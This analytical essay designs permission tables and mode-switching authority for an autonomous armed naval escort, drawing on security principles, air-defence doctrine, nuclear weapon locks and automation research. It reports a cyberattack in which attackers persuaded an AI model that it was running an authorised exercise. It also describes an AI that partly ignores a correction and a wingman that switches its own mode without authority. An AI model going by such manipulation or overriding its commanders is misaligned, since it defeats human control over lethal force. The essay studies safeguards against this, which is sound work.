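Designers can estimate the last column for an approaching threat. If the threat is at distance *d* and closing at speed *v*, the vessel must stop it before it comes within distance *m*, and the weapon needs time *w* to aim and hit, then the time left for a person to decide is:

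*t* = (*d* − *m*) / *v* − *w*

Suppose the radar first sees a missile at 15 kilometres, flying at 300 metres per second. If the vessel must stop it at least 1.5 kilometres away and the weapon needs 10 seconds, the operator has 35 seconds to decide. A fast boat first seen at 4 kilometres, moving at 20 metres per second (about 40 knots), leaves 140 seconds if it must be stopped at least 1 kilometre away. But if six missiles arrive together and one operator considers them in turn, the operator has less than six seconds for each.

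Firing at a missile and firing at a boat therefore need separate rows in the permission table, even if the weapon is the same. Annett and Giordano would give machines more latitude in collecting and sorting data, but require "immediate human evaluation and approval" for choosing and engaging targets. They accept that this takes time, and argue that people use the time to judge more accurately. Their argument is good when the target is a ship but poor when an operator has six seconds, so a rule based only on the function does not work for defend mode.

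### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out two security principles that can guide how the designer fills in the cells. The principle of least privilege is to give every program and user only the privileges needed to do the job, which limits the damage if a program goes wrong or an attacker takes it over. The principle of fail-safe defaults is to refuse access unless somebody has expressly granted it. For the escort, every cell therefore starts as "blocked", and the designer has to show that the mode's job requires each change.

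The same paper also contains a precedent for the middle option, action with a person's approval. In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder define a "prescript" as a rule someone must follow before gaining access, which gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed.

*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) describes a method for finding unnecessary permissions. The user tests an AI system on questions that resemble its real work, collects its wrong answers, and lists the permissions the system would need to act on each one. The user then removes any permission needed to act on a wrong answer but not on the right one.

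In the paper's example, an AI assistant summarises notes from a top-secret briefing for an analyst with only a secret clearance, and some lines have no classification marking. The assistant should suggest markings for a person to check and leave those lines out of the summary. It therefore keeps its permission to propose markings but loses its permissions to write them into the notes and to summarise unmarked lines. The example is hypothetical, and the paper reports no results from a real AI system.

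The method works well for the escort's observe mode. If the model's wrong answers include jamming a ferry's radio, the designers can remove the permission to jam, because no correct answer in that mode needs it. The method helps much less in strike mode, where attacking a ferry by mistake takes the same permission as attacking a warship. Designers can't remove that permission without abolishing the mode, so they have to narrow it with limits on time, area and number.

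The table below applies least privilege to the escort. "Alone" means without new human approval, "ask" means only with approval, and "drones" includes uncrewed boats as well as aircraft.

| Action | Transit | Observe | Track and propose | Defend | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Alone | Alone | Alone | Alone | Alone, inside the marked area |
| Sense | Alone, for navigation | Alone | Alone | Alone | Alone |
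| Transmit | Alone, position only | Alone, reports to its operators | Alone, reports to its operators | Alone, reports and warnings | Alone, reports to its operators |
| Track | To avoid collisions | To avoid collisions | Alone | Alone | Alone |
| Propose a target | Blocked | Blocked | Alone | Alone, missiles and drones | Alone, listed class |
| Jam | Blocked | Blocked | Ask | Alone, drone control links | Ask |
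| Fire at missiles and drones | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Alone | Blocked |
| Fire at crewed vessels | Blocked | Blocked | Ask | Blocked | Alone, listed class in the marked area |

Each mode has its own set of permissions. Strike mode is the most dangerous, but it does not include permission to shoot down missiles, because a vessel hunting ships away from its convoy has no sailors to protect, and a contact that looks like a missile could be a crewed aircraft. If each mode inherited all the permissions of the one before it, strike mode would gain this permission without anyone having asked for it.

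Some of these choices are debatable. In track-and-propose mode, the table prohibits firing at missiles even with approval, because approving each shot would usually be too slow and the operator can switch to defend mode. A navy that mostly expected single, slow drones might prefer to set this to "ask".

### Weapons free, tight and hold

Air-defence units already use a simple kind of permission setting, called weapons control status. The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-01.81* (2023), a manual on defence against drones, defines three:

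| Status | What a unit may engage |
|---|---|
| Weapons free | Any drone it has not positively identified as friendly under the rules of engagement |
| Weapons tight | Only drones it has identified as hostile under the rules of engagement |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on the order of a proper higher authority |

According to Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations*, the Army has since published a May 2025 edition, so anyone drafting a real table should check the definitions in that edition.

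Weapons free allows a unit to fire on an unidentified contact, such as a drone, and weapons tight does not. According to the 2023 manual, many friendly drones carry no equipment for identifying themselves, and both sides may fly the same model. A unit at weapons free could therefore easily shoot down its own side's drones.

None of the three statuses determines whether a person or a machine decides to fire. Weapons tight can apply to a sailor with a gun or to a computer that fires by itself. The escort therefore needs separate settings for status and mode. In defend mode at weapons tight, the vessel would fire by itself, but only at contacts it had identified as hostile.

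A commander can apply a status to one weapon system, one volume of airspace or one type of aircraft. The escort's commander could likewise set weapons free for missiles and weapons tight for uncrewed boats, since a boat is much more likely to turn out to have people aboard.

The self-defence exception makes weapons hold harder to apply to an uncrewed escort. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, every weapons control procedure includes self-defence, but this may or may not cover the defence of others, which special instructions normally settle. The escort is defending others when a missile is heading for the supply ship, and has no crew of its own to defend when the missile is heading for the escort itself. The table should therefore state whom the vessel may protect, and at what risk to third parties, rather than rely on the word "self-defence".

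### Why one number for autonomy is not enough

Another existing tool is a ten-level scale of automation that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 a person does everything, at level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies levels of this kind separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it.

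Two invented systems illustrate why that matters. One is a search drone that finds and identifies ships and suggests which to attack, but a crew carries out the attack with its own weapons. The other is a gun that relies on human lookouts to find targets and a simple computer to help sort them, then chooses among them and fires by itself. The ratings are illustrative.

| System | Sensing | Analysis | Decision | Action | Average |
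|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drone | 10 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 6.25 |
| Gun with lookouts | 1 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 6.25 |

Both systems average 6.25, but only the gun can kill someone without a person deciding to shoot. A rule that allowed systems up to level 7, for example, would allow both. The escort's track-and-propose and strike modes are nearly identical in sensing and analysis, and their most important difference is in the decision to fire.

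The four ratings describe a mode well but predict its crew's performance less reliably. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people did a simulated control task with various levels of automation, some of which failed during the task. Automating how actions were carried out helped most under normal conditions, but when the automation failed, people who no longer carried out the actions themselves were worse at recovering. This suggests that the crew of an escort in defend mode may struggle to take over if the automatic defence stops working, even if they have watched it closely.

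But results like this may not carry over to larger systems. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning report that such models were of little use in predicting performance in studies of complex process control. So a navy could use the four scales to compare its modes on paper, but it would still have to test its own crews on its own equipment.

### Permission by mode or by action

Some critics argue that permissions should depend on the action rather than the mode. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Burak Oktenli argues that the stakes of each action should determine how much human involvement it needs, rather than "a single global switch". A system might reposition itself or collect more sensor data without approval, but need a person to authorise a strike near protected civilian infrastructure.

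For every proposed action, the system would act, hand the decision to a human, hold, or abort. It would move towards human control when there was less reason to trust its sensor data, or when the proposed action did not match its own assessment. Before a high-stakes action, it would hold for a limited period and abort if it received no authorisation.

The main argument for named modes is that people can remember them. Each of the eight rows in the escort's table could be set to "alone", "ask" or "blocked", which makes 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561, possible combinations before counting narrower conditions. The five modes name five of these combinations, few enough for a crew to learn and for a tester to check all forty cells. If permission depends on the stakes, it changes with what the sensors report, and nobody can list every case beforehand. The Army's statuses have the same advantage as named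 modes, since an officer can give one in two words over a bad radio link.

Both approaches have trouble with a fairly ordinary case. The escort is in defend mode, with drones approaching, when a fast boat appears 4 kilometres away and heads for the supply ship. The boat could be remote-controlled and packed with explosives, or it could be carrying a family trying to escape the fighting.

If permissions depend only on the mode, a single label determines whether the vessel may fire on the boat. The vessel may fire without human approval if the model labels the boat "uncrewed". If the label is "crewed", the gate blocks the shot even if the boat is attacking, and an operator who wants to fire must leave defend mode while the drones are still approaching.

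Judging the action by its stakes works better here. Civilians may be present, so the stakes are high and the vessel hands the decision to the operator. On the earlier illustrative figures, the operator has 140 seconds, which is enough time to look through a camera and call the boat by radio.

If the operator does not reply, the vessel aborts its attack and a boat full of explosives reaches the supply ship. The Modern War Institute article recommends defaulting to inaction so that an irreversible attack cannot happen before someone authorises it. That suits strike mode, but the article does not cover cases like this one, where holding fire can also kill people.

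Permissions based only on stakes also set no upper limit on what the vessel may do. Suppose the escort is only meant to observe, and its model misclassifies a small sailing boat as a drifting, empty drone. Destroying an empty drone seems low-stakes, so the vessel might fire without asking. If the vessel had modes, the gate would block the shot in observe mode, however the model had classified the boat.

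An enemy can also manipulate the judgment needed to decide the stakes. The article cites a cyberattack on roughly thirty organisations, disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers persuaded an AI model that it was running an authorised defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of the attack. The article proposes enforcing permission outside the model, but the outside mechanism, like the escort's gate, may still have to rely on a model to identify who is in the boat.

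### A ceiling that stakes can only lower

The two approaches can be combined by letting the mode set a ceiling and letting the stakes of an action only lower it. If "blocked" ranks below "ask", and "ask" below "alone", the permission *p* for an action *a* in mode *m* and situation *x* is:

*p* = min( *c*(*m*, *a*), *s*(*a*, *x*) )

Here *c* is the entry in the permission table, and *s* is the most freedom that the stakes justify. The result cannot exceed *c*, however high *s* is. The crew still have five modes to remember, and they now know the most the vessel might do in each.

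The table sets the ceiling for the fast boat at "alone" if it is a drone, but the chance that people are aboard lowers this to "ask". If the operator sees on camera that the boat is empty, they can approve the shot. If there are people aboard, the boat belongs in the row for crewed vessels and the gate blocks the shot. An operator who believes those people are attacking must then either switch to track-and-propose mode and lose the automatic defence, or leave the boat to armed sailors on the supply ship.

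That is a serious drawback in the middle of an attack, and a navy might reasonably change the cell to "ask". But an operator already busy with drones might then approve attacks on crewed boats in a hurry. Meanwhile, the vessel can still sound a warning, shine a light and move between the boat and the supply ship.

The Army has a comparable one-way rule for its air-defence warnings, which rank the likelihood of an air attack. Under the 2023 manual, subordinate commanders may issue a higher warning for their own area than headquarters has set, but not a lower one.

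Defence companies are already promoting such designs. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) describes a layer of fixed rules that checks every proposed action against the rules of engagement, human authorisation and geographical limits. The company compares this to a human drone operator, who has permission to fly the drone but refers bigger decisions to superiors. It gives no test results. The comparison also makes the task look easier than it is, because the rules of engagement often depend on whether a boat is hostile, which fixed rules cannot easily check.

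Other conditions could also lower the ceiling. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes reducing an AI system's freedom as human control over it weakens. It scores that control from 0 to 1, using the worst of six measures, such as how far the system's beliefs differ from the operator's and how much its behaviour changes when someone corrects it. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the system may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 it may take no autonomous actions.

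In Sahoo's worked scenario, a surveillance drone acknowledges an order to ignore a false target but redirects only 40% of its sensor time. The score falls to 0.58, and the whole group is limited to reversible actions. Using the worst measure as the score is sensible, because good communications should not compensate for a machine that ignores corrections. But the scenario is a hypothetical calculation, and the thresholds are not based on experiments.

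Under the mixed design, if the model fails to notice the people in the boat, nothing lowers the ceiling and the vessel may fire. The assessment should therefore start by assuming that any boat has people in it and drop that assumption only on good evidence. The vessel would then refer some empty boats to the operator unnecessarily.

### How a careful table can still fail

A table that lists permissions one action at a time can miss harm that arises only when actions are combined. In defend mode, the escort is allowed to jam the radio links that control drones and to call an approaching boat by radio. Each is reasonable on its own, but if the jamming also blocks the boat's radio, its crew cannot answer the call, and the model might treat their silence as a sign of hostile intent.

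Permissions can also combine across vessels. Observe mode allows the escort to send reports, which is harmless if people read them. But if another ship automatically fires at every hostile contact the escort reports, the escort's permission to send reports lets it trigger an attack, even though nobody has changed its table.

Oktenli makes the general point that checking each step separately misses harm that comes from the sequence. Sahoo's remedy is an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score between 0 and 1 for how hard it is to undo, and the system adds up the scores and pauses for a person's approval when the total reaches a limit. In the scenario with eight drones, each drone has a budget of 5 and the group has a budget of 25. Eight full budgets would total 40, so the group has to pause before every drone can use up its own.

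Adding up scores catches a long series of slightly risky actions, but it would miss the jammed radio. Jamming might score 0.2 and calling the boat might score 0, so the total would remain far below any sensible limit. Reviewers have to look for such cases directly. Seven action classes make only 21 pairs, so reviewers can check each pair by hand to see whether one action could corrupt the evidence for the other. Longer sequences are too numerous to check by hand, so reviewers also need simulations and records of real missions.

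Permissions also tend to accumulate. Suppose crews in observe mode keep losing sight of interesting ships, so the navy lets that mode track them. A year later the navy lets it propose targets too, because it already has the tracks, and then lets it jam with approval after a drone gets too close. Each change has a good reason, but observe mode now has nearly every permission in the track-and-propose column, and operators who learned the old table still think it is harmless.

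The navy can slow this down by recording who added each permission and why, and by comparing the table with the vessel's log. A permission unused for a year is a candidate for removal, unless it exists for emergencies. When a job needs more permissions, creating a new mode with a new name is safer than expanding an existing one.

The last problem can arise without any change to the table. In track-and-propose mode an operator must approve each attack, but may approve every proposal, including the wrong ones. The vessel then operates in effect as if it were in strike mode.

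Telling operators to pay attention is unlikely to fix this. An FAA design standard for American civil aviation requires that users have an active role with meaningful tasks at every level of automation, because people cannot stay aware of a system's state by passively watching it. Pressing "approve" is barely a task, but operators would have a more active role if they had to identify the ship from the camera picture before seeing the model's label. This would take longer, but operators usually have minutes to spare in this mode.

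Even a careful operator may receive a request for approval too late. In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Annett and Giordano argue that by the time an AI system requests approval for a strike, it has already positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that limit the human's choices. For example, the escort might follow one boat for an hour and neglect three others, so the operator sees only one serious candidate for a strike.

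Annett and Giordano reject requiring approval for every intermediate step because it would be too slow. They would build the commander's intentions into the software as weights that favour slow-changing goals or quick reactions, depending on the circumstances. The article gives no example of such weights for a real decision and reports no trial, so its account of the problem is more convincing than its solution. A simpler change to the permission table would deal with part of the problem. In track-and-propose mode, the vessel could request approval before it concentrates on one contact at the expense of others, and again before it moves within weapons range.

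## Deciding who may switch modes

The permission table sets what the escort may do in each mode, but whoever changes the mode chooses which column applies. An operator who can switch the escort to strike mode at any moment effectively holds every permission in the strike column. The navy therefore needs a second table showing who may make each switch.

American policy gives little guidance on who may switch modes. As Wood (2026) notes in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, a philosophical paper on human control, Directive 3000.09 requires "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". The clause does not specify which operators may do this or what rank they must hold.

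### From a list of switches to a table

The vessel can switch from each of its five modes to any of the other four, which makes twenty possible switches. The first step is to find the switches that raise permission, meaning those that let the vessel use force by itself in any way the old mode did not allow. The four switches into defend mode and the four into strike mode do this. Switching from strike to defend is a raise, even though defend sounds milder, because it adds permission to shoot at missiles and drones.

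For each raise, the navy then works out how long there is to decide. It looks for the lowest post whose holder may lawfully order that use of force, can see enough of the situation to judge it, and will answer in time. If no post meets all these conditions, someone with the authority has to decide beforehand. Every post also needs a named deputy, because its holder may be asleep, wounded or out of radio contact.

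Of the people involved, the operator responds fastest and sees the sensor picture, but may know little about what other ships are doing. The unit commander, here an officer aboard the supply ship, knows the convoy's orders and is responsible for its safety. Higher headquarters knows most about civilian traffic and the political situation, but it may take minutes to reply and depends on a radio link. A legal adviser advises the commander but does not make the decision. A maintenance technician needs deep access to the software but has no authority to order force. The machine is faster than any of them but has no legal authority, so it may switch modes only when a person has authorised it to do so in advance.

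| Switch | Operator | Unit commander | Higher headquarters | Legal adviser | Technician | The vessel itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between transit, observe, and track and propose | Yes | Yes | By order to the commander | No part | No | Only towards transit |
| Into defend | Yes, if the commander authorised it beforehand | Yes | Sets the conditions | Advises on the conditions beforehand | No | Only on events the commander listed beforehand |
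| Into strike | Carries out the switch after both approvals | First approval | Second approval | Advises before the approvals | No | Never |
| Out of strike to a lower mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | May urge it | No | Yes |
| Out of defend to a lower mode | Yes, with a second person if a threat is approaching | Yes | By order to the commander | May urge it | No | Only after a fault, with an alarm |
| Into any mode for maintenance | No | Releases the vessel for the work | No part | No part | Yes, in port with the launcher disconnected | No |

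A table like this is more useful than a label such as "human in the loop". DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that a person's place depends on how the loop is defined. A driver who sets adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is the whole journey, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance. People could likewise give different labels to an officer who puts the escort into strike mode, but they would have little reason to disagree about who made the switch.

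The legal adviser's place in the table depends on timing. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical case in which an AI system recommends a target, the commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The article proposes a script of five questions for the legal officer, one of which is whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. That leaves six seconds per question, which is only enough time to read out an answer already worked out. On the escort, the adviser can help more before the switch into strike mode, when there is time to look at the chart and ask which fishing fleets use the area.

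### Roles and separate duties

The selector has to apply the table to people who change watch every few hours. Role-based access control, which the computer scientists David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn set out in 1992, attaches rights to roles and assigns people to those roles. When one lieutenant hands over the role of operator to another at eight in the morning, the selector starts rejecting the first lieutenant's requests without anyone having to edit the table.

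Assigning permissions by role makes it easy to see who could have switched modes, provided that people do not share logins. It does not show whether the person understands the situation. A lieutenant who takes over the watch at eight has full rights a minute later, perhaps before hearing that a hospital ship is due.

Small crews also tend to give one person several roles, which can defeat the purpose of the table. Separation of duties prevents this by dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. A static rule forbids certain combinations of roles, so the technician who installs the strike module may never hold the role that approves strike mode. A dynamic rule allows someone to hold both roles but not to use both for the same request, so a deputy commander who asked for strike mode could not approve that request later while standing in at headquarters.

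Saltzer and Schroeder included a version of two-person approval in their 1975 principles. They observed that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, and gave bank deposit boxes and nuclear weapons as examples. Suppose two people judge independently and each wrongly approves one bad request in ten. Together they approve one in a hundred. But if each can answer in time on 95% of occasions, both will answer on only about 90%, so good requests fail roughly twice as often as with one person.

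Allowing any two of three people to approve raises the chance of a timely answer to over 99%. It also raises the chance of a wrong approval to nearly 3% if all three consider the request.

In practice the two people rarely judge independently. A junior officer may be reluctant to contradict a senior one, and both may rely on the same model's label. The second person should therefore judge from the camera picture and answer before learning what the first decided.

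The Cove's article proposes a "second pair of eyes" rule for some AI-recommended strikes, under which each unit would specify the rank of the second authority and the maximum delay. The maximum delay is the most useful part, because to set one the navy must decide what happens when the second person does not answer. For strike mode, a failure to answer within that time should count as a refusal.

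### Many may lower, few may raise

The rules in the table are deliberately stricter for switching to a more aggressive mode than for switching back. Entering strike mode takes two approvals, but one operator, one officer or the vessel itself can end it. This is because switching to a more aggressive mode by mistake can kill people before anyone notices, whereas switching back by mistake usually means only missing an opportunity.

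That reasoning is much weaker for defend mode. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun never fired because it was in standby, though nobody can know whether it would have stopped either missile. In July 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter in the same waters and shot it down, killing 290 people. A rule that only guards against mistaken attacks makes it more likely that a ship will fail to defend itself.

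An operator should still be able to stop a shot in defend mode alone, because there is no time to find a second person if the escort is about to shoot at an airliner. Stopping a shot should therefore be separate from leaving the mode. Any operator can instantly block fire at one contact while the vessel keeps defending the convoy against everything else. Leaving defend mode while missiles or drones are approaching requires a second person. An operator who thinks the model is misidentifying everything can block all fire for a few seconds while calling the commander.

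### Locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear forces have dealt with a harsher version of this conflict, known as the "always/never" problem, since the 1950s. A nuclear weapon should always work when the proper authority orders its use and never work otherwise. Safeguards against unauthorized or accidental use, such as another lock or another signature, can also make the weapon less likely to work when ordered.

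One option is two-person control, which requires at least two authorised people to be present for a sensitive task, each able to recognise if the other does something wrong. American missile crews turn launch keys together, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule protects against one rogue or confused officer, but not against two who agree or against a mistaken order.

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into the weapon. It blocks arming until somebody enters the right code, and later versions disable themselves after too many wrong attempts. The crew can guard, move and load the weapon without knowing the code, which headquarters sends with the order. Entering the code only unlocks the weapon, and launching it remains a separate decision.

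The United States introduced these locks because it had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. Members of Congress who visited in 1960 found American bombs on allied aircraft, with very little to stop an allied pilot from taking off with one. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. American missile submarines did not have them for decades, because a submerged crew might not be able to receive a code once a war started.

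People who care most about "always" sometimes undermine such locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept a similar launch code for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977, to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Whether or not it is true, any navy would face the same temptation if its crews needed a code to use their defences.

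In the early 1990s, the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguished two ways to control nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the power to use the weapons, which lowers the risk of unauthorised use. Under delegative control, they give commanders more freedom to act, which makes it more likely that the weapons can be used when needed. A government can mix the two. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, including air defence, where asking Washington could have taken too long.

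The escort needs a similar mixture. Strike mode calls for assertive control, and the navy could encrypt the strike module so that the vessel cannot load it without a key from headquarters. Someone who stole the vessel or bribed the operator would still need that key. Defend mode calls for delegative control, under conditions set beforehand.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in several ways, mainly in how long people have to decide and how often they must do so. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to travel between continents, which leaves a president perhaps ten minutes to decide, while the escort's crew may have half a minute. Nuclear orders are also extremely rare, whereas a navy with 200 escorts that each change mode ten times a day would make 2,000 switches daily. If each switch took two people 40 seconds, approvals would take about 44 hours of staff time a day.

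An officer who unlocks strike mode approves a search for targets that nobody has identified yet, whereas planners have normally chosen the targets before a president orders a nuclear attack. A code can prove that the right officer gave the order, but it can't prevent the model from later mistaking a ferry for a warship.

Governments treat nuclear decisions as a special case partly for these reasons. DiNapoli cites a 2024 White House framework that prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. He notes that the United States had no such universal standard for AI in ordinary targeting.

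### Thirty-seven seconds

Suppose the escort is in observe mode when its radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying towards the supply ship at 300 metres per second. The missile will arrive in about 67 seconds (20,000 / 300). If classifying the contact takes 10 seconds and the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it, about 37 seconds remain for a decision. A two-person approval that takes 40 seconds is therefore about three seconds too slow. These figures are illustrative.

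This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the interceptor can meet the missile right beside the supply ship. Stopping the missile 1.5 kilometres out, as in the earlier example, would leave 5 fewer seconds, and switching the software in control also takes time. A missile twice as fast would leave only about 3 seconds. A better radar would help, but two-person approval would only just work with a radar range of 21 kilometres, and a rule should not depend on one kilometre of range.

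One operator who needs 15 seconds could make the switch alone if they are watching the screen, are not handling something else and face only one missile. The commander can avoid relying on this by authorising defend mode before the convoy enters dangerous water, so that the vessel is already in that mode when the missile appears. The operator then no longer has to approve the shot and has the same 37 seconds to stop it if it is a mistake.

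Boardman and McNeish, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, reach a similar conclusion in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. They say live supervision may be too slow for defence against threats such as incoming missiles. The chain of command must then exercise control earlier, by setting bounds on time, area and behaviour. They warn that this makes the earlier decision matter more, because the commander has to foresee the awkward cases. For the escort, these include a friendly helicopter returning with a dead radio or an airliner that has strayed off its route.

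If defend mode is authorised for hours to deal with an attack that lasts one minute, the vessel will have permission to shoot during long periods when there is nothing it should shoot at. The authorisation therefore needs limits.

Strike mode can have a slower approval rule because its targets are ships, which move more slowly than missiles. A warship moving at 10 metres per second takes 67 minutes to cross an area 40 kilometres wide. If the two approvals take 15 minutes, the warship moves 9 kilometres, and the escort can usually still find it. Sometimes the warship will get away and the navy will lose a chance to attack, but the same delay in defend mode could lose the supply ship.

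The one urgent case is an enemy warship about to fire on the convoy. Because a person has already identified that ship, the operator can approve an attack on it in track-and-propose mode, without letting the vessel choose among all ships of a class.

### Whether the vessel may switch itself

The vessel can react faster than any operator, which is one reason to let it enter defend mode whenever it detects an attack. Human-factors researchers have studied for decades whether the person or the system should make such changes. They call automation adaptable when a person changes its level during use and adaptive when the system changes its own level, definitions that the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) also uses. In the 2022 review *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, Calhoun favours adaptable automation and calls it the forefront of human-automation teaming.

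Calhoun's earlier work at the Air Force Research Laboratory gives this view some support, though less than the title suggests. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise a series of experiments in which one person supervised several simulated drones. In one experiment, each participant controlled how far the computer automated an image-analysis task in some trials, while in others the computer changed the level according to the participant's performance. When participants controlled the level, they were slightly better at a separate task, noticing changes on the display, but slightly slower at analysing the images, probably because managing the automation is itself work. The summary reports no sample size for this comparison.

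Participants' personalities also affected which level they chose. Highly extraverted people tended to choose the highest level, at which the computer acted unless they vetoed it. Less extraverted people chose a level at which it waited for their consent. These two levels nearly match the escort's defend mode and track-and-propose mode. If whoever is on watch makes the choice, the amount of human control may depend on that person's personality, which is a good reason for the commander to set the conditions.

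An earlier adaptive design tended to keep people at a high level of automation, where complacency is more likely. The computer raised the level when people struggled, and this improved their performance compared with a fixed level. But the better performance made it harder to meet the criteria for reducing automation, so increases outnumbered decreases. Ruff and Calhoun describe a second version that made decreases easier than increases. It still improved speed and accuracy over a fixed level, and it kept people more involved. This gives some experimental support for an asymmetric rule, although the task was sorting images, not firing weapons.

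Another of the team's experiments raises doubt about why adaptive automation helped. In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) divided 24 participants into two groups. The automation level changed with performance for one group and with elapsed time for the other. The groups' performance did not differ significantly. Perhaps any change of level makes people more alert, but the study could also have been too small to detect a moderate difference.

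The clearest recent result in favour of letting the machine switch modes comes from a driving study. In *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle Itself?*, Melman, Weijerman and colleagues (2022) had 24 people aged 22 to 30 drive a simulator at a fixed 100 kilometres an hour. In one condition, the car switched between a more sensitive and a less sensitive steering setting at set places. In another, a dashboard arrow recommended a switch at the same places and the driver pressed a button to make it. On curves, drivers stayed in lane better and reported less effort when the car made the switch, but a substantial share of them ranked the automatic system low.

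The researchers had chosen the car's switching points, so it never switched at the wrong moment, and nobody was trying to deceive it. The escort would not have these advantages. Melman and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which changes started by the machine increased people's workload because the triggers were confusing or inappropriate.

People who control the switch may leave the automation on. In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023), participants who could choose the mode kept a robot in autonomous mode roughly 80% of the time. An expert did so 63% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Workload was somewhat lower when only the human could switch modes than when the machine could too (31 versus 37.5 on a standard 100-point scale), but this difference could also be due to chance.

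Wider reviews do not settle who should switch modes. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology*, a meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025 in industrially relevant settings, finds that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety. Trust was healthier when the operator's condition or an outside event triggered the change. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) selected 133 articles for full reading in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a US Army review, but only 13 had applied adaptive automation. Most of the rest were reviews or design proposals. Vogl and colleagues recommend that pilots always be able to intervene manually.

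None of these experiments gave a machine the right to use force, and none had an enemy who was trying to set off the trigger, so they support fairly modest rules for the escort. The vessel may enter defend mode by itself if the commander has authorised it beforehand and a listed event occurs, such as a fast contact heading for the convoy. The trigger should be an external event, never the operator's workload. An overloaded operator needs help sorting contacts. If the vessel responded to the overload by giving itself permission to fire, it would be most dangerous when its supervisor had the least attention to spare.

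An enemy can still imitate a listed event. A cheap decoy that flies like a missile could make the escort leave track-and-propose mode, cancel an approved attack and fire interceptors. A vessel in serious danger of missile attack should therefore already be in defend mode, with self-switching kept for surprises. Nothing in strike mode requires a reaction within seconds, so the vessel should never enter it on its own.

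DiNapoli gives a harder example, in which an uncrewed wingman leaves its assigned mission to deal with a threat to the crewed aircraft beside it. The pilot chose the mission but not the departure from it. If the pilot's commander listed such threats in advance, the wingman is acting on authority a person gave it. Otherwise, it has in effect switched its own mode without authority, even if the result is helpful.

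### Emergencies and forged orders

Any such table will at some point stop a sensible person from doing the right thing. Hospitals have the same problem with patient records, and many let doctors "break the glass" in an emergency by opening a record without the usual permission. The system grants access at once, alerts a supervisor and logs the access for later review.

The escort could have a similar override for defend mode. If missiles appear before the commander has authorised the mode, the operator could enter it alone. An alarm would then sound on the commander's console, and the commander could reverse the switch. Reviewers should later judge whether the operator acted reasonably on what the screen showed, since operators who expect punishment for every false alarm will hesitate when the threat is real. Strike mode should have no override, because one person could then bypass both approvals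 by declaring an emergency.

The selector also has to verify who is requesting a switch. Passwords are poorly suited to this during an attack, when smoke in people's eyes or blood on their hands can make them hard to enter. It is better for crew members to prove their identity at the start of the watch and then wear a token that confirms it, so that switching into defend mode takes a single deliberate action. For strike mode, there is time to check both people's identities again.

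Orders that arrive by radio need a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. A familiar voice is no longer good evidence that an order is genuine, because software can copy a voice from a short recording. Each order should also carry a serial number. Without one, an enemy could record a valid order and replay it before the selector rejects it as too old. Signatures do not help if the enemy has captured the console and its key, which is another reason to keep the two approvals for strike mode in different places.

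Designers can check orders to leave strike mode less strictly than orders to enter it, since the worst a forged order to leave can do is end an attack. Orders to leave defend mode also lower the system's permissions, but they need the same signature as orders to enter it, because an enemy who forged one could switch off the convoy's defences a minute before the missiles arrive.

### Responsibility for a switch

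Wood argues, against some critics, that a person who sets the limits of an autonomous system and deploys it can remain responsible for what it does, even if they cannot intervene later. The critics conclude that when an officer puts the escort into strike mode and it sinks a ferry, nobody is properly responsible, because the officer did not choose the ferry.

Wood gives the example of a thermostat that learns to keep an office comfortable for its owner. A colleague with a medical condition visits, and the room is too cold for him. The thermostat has no information about the visitor, but it is still under its owner's control, and the owner is at fault for forgetting to adjust it. Wood holds that a weapon operating within limits a person has chosen can likewise extend that person's will instead of replacing it.

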